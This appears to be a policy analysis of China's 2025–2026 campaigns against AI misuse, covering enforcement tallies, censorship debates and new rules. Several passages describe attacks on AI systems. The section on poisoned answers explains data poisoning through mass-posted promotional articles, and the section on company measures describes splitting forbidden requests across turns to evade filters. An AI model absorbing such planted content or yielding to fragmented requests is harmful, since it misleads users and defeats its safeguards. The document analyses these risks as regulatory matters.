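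In June, the CAC included this case in a list of typical AI rumours and warned that users who do not check AI output risk amplifying falsehoods. Sixth Tone's account does not establish what the nine people believed, and the police acted before the campaign began, so the case does not directly test the notice. But it suggests that the word "maliciously" may not protect users. According to Sixth Tone, the public security law allows up to ten days' detention for spreading rumours, and more serious offences can lead to prison.

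The vaguest entry concerns "arbitrary guesses and malicious interpretations of major policies". The CAC's list includes a clear example. After Guangzhou restricted electric bicycles in December 2023, a group in Sichuan published AI-generated articles falsely claiming that the city would be the first in China to ban food delivery. The claim alarmed delivery riders, and the group had recruited part-time workers to produce such articles in bulk. A harder case would be a rider who used a chatbot to help write a post predicting that the restrictions would make deliveries impossible in practice. Whether that post was "malicious" would depend on the rider's motive and on who was judging it, not on whether the prediction was correct or AI was used.

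### Protecting people and policing opinion

Critics of Qinglang have long regarded such categories as a means of political censorship, though they mostly argued this about the December 2023 campaign or Chinese AI rules in general. Zhou (2023) expected censorship of "wrong values" and of criticism of the Party to intensify, and Mendoza (2023), in *China internet censors target pessimism and AI*, saw an attempt to control how people talk about the economy. The South China Morning Post reported that Douyin posts by buyers of unfinished homes had been disappearing for months. One couple in Henan had documented their struggle with a developer, and most of their accounts were suspended in late November, shortly before the campaign notice. The campaign therefore cannot have caused the suspensions, but the example shows what sort of "pessimism" was already at risk.

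The 2025 notice gives this objection some support. Its first entry on rumours lists current politics and public policy first, ahead of disasters. Its entry on impersonation includes "spoofing" public and historical figures, which could cover satire. During the National Day holiday in 2024, people shared many videos in which a cloned voice of Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, complained about traffic jams. Lei had a fair grievance, but applying the same rule to a parody of an official would protect the official from ridicule.

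Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that censorship becomes invisible when a model does not generate anything outside approved limits. The technical safeguards the CAC demanded in the first phase could work this way, because a filter that recognises requests to undress someone can also recognise questions about Xi Jinping. Jiang reports that platforms in Zhejiang intercepted or cleared more than 25.5 million illegal items and "queries" during the first phase, but gives no breakdown by subject.

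Automation can apply a term like "malicious" only to a limited extent. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, explains that AI tools do the first scan on Chinese platforms and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator who is now an activist, adds that people use puns and coded language to get past the software, and that repression leaves censors with fewer examples for training it. The system is less thorough as a result, but this hardly makes it fairer to the people it catches.

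The regulator's stated aims also deserve some weight. Most of the thirteen problems involve an identifiable victim or a commercial fraud, and Chinese courts independently treat cloned voices and faces as violations of personal rights. According to Sixth Tone, the rumours on the CAC's June list were false, and several came from companies seeking advertising traffic. One such company made a fake video of a huge factory fire in Shaoxing, and two people received 13 months in prison for it. But the CAC chose those cases itself, and a regulator has no reason to advertise the removal of a true or merely critical post. The objection is therefore strong against the entries on policy and parody but weak against those on undressing, fraud and fake sellers. It would be most useful to know how much of the enforcement fell under each group.

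### The first-phase results and Shanghai's share

On 20 June 2025, the CAC reported that regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, apps and AI agents, in the first phase, along with more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and 3,700 accounts. English-language sources differ on what this involved. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) says the accounts were "shut down", while Jiang says they were "handled", which could include a temporary mute. Digital Policy Alert says the products were removed, but CGTN says only that regulators "addressed issues" with them.

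Shanghai had published its own figures about a week earlier. TechNode reported them on 12 June.

| | National, 20 June | Shanghai, about 12 June | Shanghai as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | over 3,500 | about 2,700 (agents only) | 77% |
| Items of content | over 960,000 | over 820,000 | 85% |
| Accounts | over 3,700 | over 1,400 | 38% |

Part of the explanation is probably where companies are based, since Shanghai's office was responsible for Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD. Agent totals may also grow quickly, since users can create hundreds of agents on one platform and the platform can delete them just as fast. Shanghai's regulator may also have been more active.

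Even so, the shares look too high. If Shanghai's numbers are part of the national total, the rest of China accounted for only about 140,000 items and 800 products, even though Tencent, Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou and Alibaba all have their headquarters elsewhere. The ratio of content to accounts is also odd, at about 590 items per account in Shanghai and roughly 60 in the rest of the country. Shanghai may have counted deletions that other offices left out, or the CAC may have excluded some of Shanghai's deletions from the national figure.

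The local counts cannot all be parts of the national total, because Zhejiang's 25.5 million interceptions are more than 26 times the national total for content. Zhejiang's count includes queries, which a platform can block before any content exists, and perhaps posts that the platform's filters stopped before publication. Beijing, by contrast, opened a channel for the public to report AI misuse and handled 26 reports. The percentages in the table are therefore only a rough sign that enforcement was concentrated in a few places, and do not measure where misuse occurred.

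For the second phase, the CAC promised to build technical monitoring systems and standardise penalties while it worked through the seven problems. No tally of that phase has come to light, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the campaign stops at 20 June. In November 2025 the CAC announced that platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation, but this was more than three months after the scheduled end and covered only one kind of offence. The 5.6 million posts in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) are from the 2026 campaign, not this one. Policy rumours, parody and water armies were all second-phase problems, so the missing results are the ones most relevant to the dispute about censorship.

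## The 2026 campaign and the place of campaigns in Chinese AI regulation

After the 2025 campaign the CAC continued to act against AI-generated content, mostly over missing labels. On 25 November 2025 it announced penalties for a batch of apps that had left out visible labels or metadata. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, these ranged from a summons to removal from app stores. In February 2026 the regulator reported that a larger sweep of unlabelled content had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. TechNode lists fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures among the violations. A one-month campaign in Beijing followed in March. On 28 April the CAC announced that regulators had punished three platforms and the responsible individuals over labelling violations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated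 content labeling violations* (2026).

Two days later it launched a four-month national campaign, 清朗·整治AI应用乱象 ("rectifying disorder in AI applications"). Like the 2025 campaign, it dealt first with models, training data and products, and then with content. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists unfiled models, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling as targets of the first phase. The second phase covered misinformation, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and coordinated manipulation. Most of these were also targets in 2025.

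### Poisoned answers and altered classics

The new targets included data poisoning and security threats from AI agents and "digital humans" (computer-generated presenters and characters), according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Data poisoning (数据投毒) means planting material in the data that an AI system learns from or looks up, to distort its output. 数据猿's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* describes a commercial version that the state broadcaster exposed in its consumer-rights programme that March. A merchant pays a firm for "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), the chatbot equivalent of search engine optimisation. The firm posts many promotional articles online with the right keywords, and chatbots that take them in start recommending the merchant.

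If someone asks a chatbot which air purifier to buy, it may search the web, find thirty articles praising the same obscure brand, and treat their agreement as evidence that the product is good. Nobody has to break into the model for this to happen, and each article might pass as ordinary advertising, so the regulator has to decide when marketing becomes poisoning. Invented test results are an easy case, but a company that publishes thirty accurate articles about its own product is also trying to influence the chatbot's answer.

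The Ministry of State Security also treats poisoning as a security problem. According to 数据猿, the ministry warned that hostile foreign forces were using GEO to spread rumours through chatbots. Trivium China, a policy research firm, dates the warning to 21 April, nine days before the campaign began.

The campaign also covered open datasets, which developers can download to train models. Removing a dataset can affect many future models at once, so it is a purer form of source governance than deleting posts. However, removal doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

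Two other additions concerned taste and culture. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes "digital swill" (数字泔水) as low-grade AI content with muddled logic, harmful values and distorted cultural narratives. The campaign also targeted AI versions of classic literature that misrepresent the originals. The broadcasting regulator had begun the year with its own drive against AI-altered clips of television dramas, including those based on the four great classical novels. People's Daily (2026) notes that fans were re-editing and redubbing such dramas long before AI, often out of affection for them. AI has made the altered scenes much more convincing, but "muddled logic" is a defect of quality, and a plainly comic cartoon about the Monkey King can have it without deceiving anyone.

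### What the CAC reported

On 6 July the CAC published results for the first phase. Regulators and platforms had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 6 million items of content and 26,000 accounts, and had taken down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open datasets. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) says the products were removed and the accounts shut down, but the Chinese verb used for both, 处置, means only "dealt with".

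新华社 also carried the CAC's account of what individual companies had done:

- Huawei added a check to its app store for whether a generative AI app has filed and labels its output.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which are compact signatures of known files.
- Zhipu, a model developer, built a moderation model that handles several media and added cross-checks for conversations in which a user's intent reverses over several turns.
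- DeepSeek built anomaly detection into the collection and preparation of its data, to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models.

Huawei's check can stop an unfiled app from reaching its store, but the app's maker can still offer the service on a website. Fingerprints work well against copies but poorly against new material, which anyone with a generator can produce in seconds. Zhipu's cross-checks address a weakness of filters that read one message at a time, since someone can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. DeepSeek's detection could catch poisoned training data, but if it covers only training, it would miss GEO articles that a chatbot finds through a web search. The CAC published no test results for any of these measures.

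The second-phase results, published on 2 September, covered more than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These must be separate from the July figures, because a running total could not have fallen below July's 6 million items. In total, the campaign therefore dealt with about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts. Xinhua reports that platforms had enlarged their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations, and that app stores had re-tested samples of the apps they already carried.

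The CAC illustrated the second phase with seven groups of typical cases. One group covered accounts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat that had used AI to rewrite *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, overturning the characters' personalities and inventing lurid plots to attract views. Another covered accounts that promoted "hosting" software (托管) for running water armies. The CAC also named services whose AI agents had pornographic cover images, profiles or dialogue. It threatened these services with warnings, fines, removal or closure if their operators refused to make corrections. It said only that platforms had dealt with the accounts under the law and their user agreements, so the cases are clearer about what the regulator objects to than about the penalties.

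### Why the tallies grew

The first phases of the two AI campaigns are the easiest to compare because both focused on sources and the CAC published totals for each.

| | First phase, 2025 | First phase, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | 20 June | 6 July | |
| AI products | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | 4 times |
| Items of content | over 960,000 | over 6 million | 6 times |
| Accounts | about 3,700 | over 26,000 | 7 times |
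| AI-related goods | not reported | over 1,300 | |
| Open datasets | not reported | 9 | |

Part of the increase is due to a longer reporting period. Both campaigns began on 30 April, but the CAC reported after 51 days in 2025 and after 67 in 2026. The number of items per day rose a little less than fivefold.

There was also far more AI content to find. Xinhua reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were made in China in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. If output kept growing at a similar rate, removals could rise sixfold even if a smaller share of content was bad, or if regulators caught a smaller share of the bad content. The figures are not enough to tell which of these happened, or whether misuse itself grew sixfold.

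Regulators probably worked harder as well. They had a year's experience, labelling rules in force and a dedicated channel for public reports. A wider definition would also have raised the totals, because a post stuffed with keywords for chatbots might have counted as spam in 2025 and as data poisoning in 2026. The method of counting may have changed too, since the CAC's summary of AI products lists websites in 2026 but listed mini-programs, apps and agents in 2025. Shanghai's and Zhejiang's totals for 2025 did not match the national ones, so small differences are unreliable, but a change in counting alone would not easily explain a fourfold rise in products.

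The CAC could make the tallies more useful by publishing how many products it examined. Finding fault with 14,000 products would mean China has a serious compliance problem if inspectors checked 20,000, but 14,000 would be a small share of 10 million.

### Rules made since September 2025

The 2026 campaign had more law to draw on than its predecessor. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) notes that China still has no statute devoted to AI. Regulators therefore rely on general laws and on rules for particular uses, an approach that The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls "small-incision". An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article devoted to AI. The article mostly states policy, including support for research and stronger monitoring of risks, and leaves the detailed duties to other rules.

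The most detailed new rules are the interim measures on human-like AI services, which the CAC published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, during the campaign's second phase. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. Providers must tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, verify ages, and never offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. They may not aim to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent. If a user says they are about to harm themselves, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch such a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or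 100,000 monthly users.

The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) includes customer service agents in the measures' scope, but the Han Kun survey says that ordinary customer service, question-answering and work assistants fall outside it. The survey's reading fits the definition better, since few people have a continuing emotional relationship with a customer service agent.

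In March 2026, trial measures on ethics review also took effect, requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees for certain AI work. In April the CAC published draft rules on digital humans. These would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen throughout, and would require providers to delete a real person's digital double if that person withdraws consent. This would partly resolve the question of copied faces that the 2025 campaign left open, at least for living people. Courts are also developing rules, and China Law & Practice (2026) reports that in September the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on liability in AI disputes.

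### Enforcement, rehearsal or substitute

The AI campaigns look like enforcement of existing rules when they target filing and labelling, but much less so when they target cultural content. The Next Web argues that the newer rules gave the 2026 campaign "substantially more legal teeth". The Han Kun survey covers seven sets of rules, however, and none of them, as summarised there, includes a standard for cartoon plots. General rules on online content may cover some of this cultural material, but "digital swill" is the campaign's own category.

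Another view is that the CAC uses the campaigns to try out duties before they become binding. Labelling is the usual example. Wininger (2025) shows in *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”* that the notice of 30 April 2025 called for stronger management of content labels four months before the labelling measures took effect. But the deep synthesis provisions had required some labels since 2023, and the CAC had issued the final labelling measures before the campaign began, so the campaign came too late to test whether the duties were a good idea.

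The idea that campaigns are rehearsals for later rules has stronger support outside labelling. From September to November 2025, a Qinglang campaign targeted the incitement of antagonism between groups. On 26 December, according to Bird & Bird, the CAC issued a "negative list" that forbids influencers from encouraging group confrontation. The algorithm campaign of 2024–25 also preceded a negative list, and the 2025 AI campaign targeted sexual dialogue from chat companions a year before the measures on human-like AI. This order of events does not prove that the campaigns led to the rules, since the same scandals could have prompted both. Data poisoning will be a good test of the idea, because the survey describes no rule aimed at people who plant material for other companies' models.

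The least flattering explanation is that the campaigns make up for weak routine enforcement. The filing duty for generative AI dates from August 2023, yet unfiled models were among the first targets in 2026. The filing system also covers only a small part of what people use. According to Bird & Bird, 611 services had filed and 306 applications had registered by 1 November 2025. The campaign's first phase dealt with about 14,000 products in ten weeks, roughly 15 times as many. Many of these were probably agents that users had built on large platforms and that might not need their own filing, so the figure does not mean that 14,000 companies had evaded the rules.

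The CAC is also active between campaigns, however. It accepted 73 filings in September and October 2025 alone, and it acted on labels in November, February and April. The campaigns seem mainly to enforce existing rules on filing and labels, in bursts because routine supervision cannot keep up. They also let the CAC act on new problems before it has written rules for them.

### Speed, relapse and excess

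The best argument for using campaigns is speed. The labelling measures took about a year to go from draft to effective date, while data poisoning became a national enforcement target about six weeks after a television exposé. Trivium China (2026) reports that the CAC's legal bureau defended a "small, fast, flexible" approach in an explainer on the human-like AI measures. The bureau was discussing rules, but its reasoning applies even better to campaigns, which need no consultation period.

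Campaigns also help local offices coordinate. When a toolmaker, a merchant and a platform are in different provinces, a single notice gives all three local offices the same priorities at the same time. For the 2026 campaign, Guangdong's office set up a mechanism with other local departments and combined technical patrols with human review, on-site supervision and summonses. It is unclear how much this improved on ordinary cooperation, because the CAC reported no cases that departments had previously failed to resolve.

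Whether violations return after a campaign is harder to establish. The signs are not encouraging. Undressing tools were still on sale a year after the 2025 campaign, and AI impersonators were again among the typical cases in September 2026, ten months after platforms had acted against 11,000 such accounts. But these cases do not prove that enforcement had no effect, particularly when the technology is spreading this quickly. To measure relapse, a researcher would need to run the same searches for undressing tools or cloned celebrities before a campaign, at its end and perhaps six months later, and check whether sellers had moved to private groups. The CAC's results only count what it found and dealt with, so even a complete relapse would leave them unchanged and might increase the following year's total.

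The totals also do not show whether platforms removed too much, because the CAC did not report how many users appealed or how many posts platforms restored. The new face and voice libraries create a risk of excessive removal. A matching system can detect a public figure's face in a synthetic video, but it cannot easily distinguish a fraudulent advertisement from a joke, so platforms may delete both.

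Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, so that systems restrict content before anyone publishes it. In the organisation's own tests, the model Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and about 4 June 1989. The tests are good evidence of political restrictions in a Chinese model, but they do not measure how many lawful posts a Qinglang campaign removes. Together, the findings suggest that much of the restriction would continue if the campaigns stopped.

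Other requirements may be enforced less strictly than they are written. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the safety standard for generative AI, includes a note expressing doubt that the standard's more stringent measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release models. Rules on training data are probably among the harder ones to enforce, because finding unlicensed books in a training set takes access to the data and a great deal of time, while an inspector can see a missing label on a screen.

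### Risks outside the notices

Neither the thirteen problems in the 2025 notice nor the 2026 targets that MLex and Xinhua describe include loss of control, in which an advanced model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The closest is the concern about the security of AI agents, but the agent cases that the CAC published involve pornography and harm to minors. MiniMax, another model developer, reported blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. That risk is serious, but it depends on a person with bad intentions.

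The omission partly reflects the limits of what a campaign can do. Local offices and platforms look for posts, accounts and products that are already public, so they cannot easily find a dangerous tendency in a model that a company is still testing internally. The measures on generative AI also exempt research and in-house use.

Chinese rules address autonomy elsewhere, in the ethics measures of March 2026. These require outside experts to re-examine plans for highly autonomous decision systems in safety-sensitive settings, models that can steer public opinion, and systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health. According to the Han Kun survey, a project can skip this review if it has already had an ethics review as part of a filing or registration under the other AI rules. For those projects, a thorough filing matters more than anything a campaign might find later.
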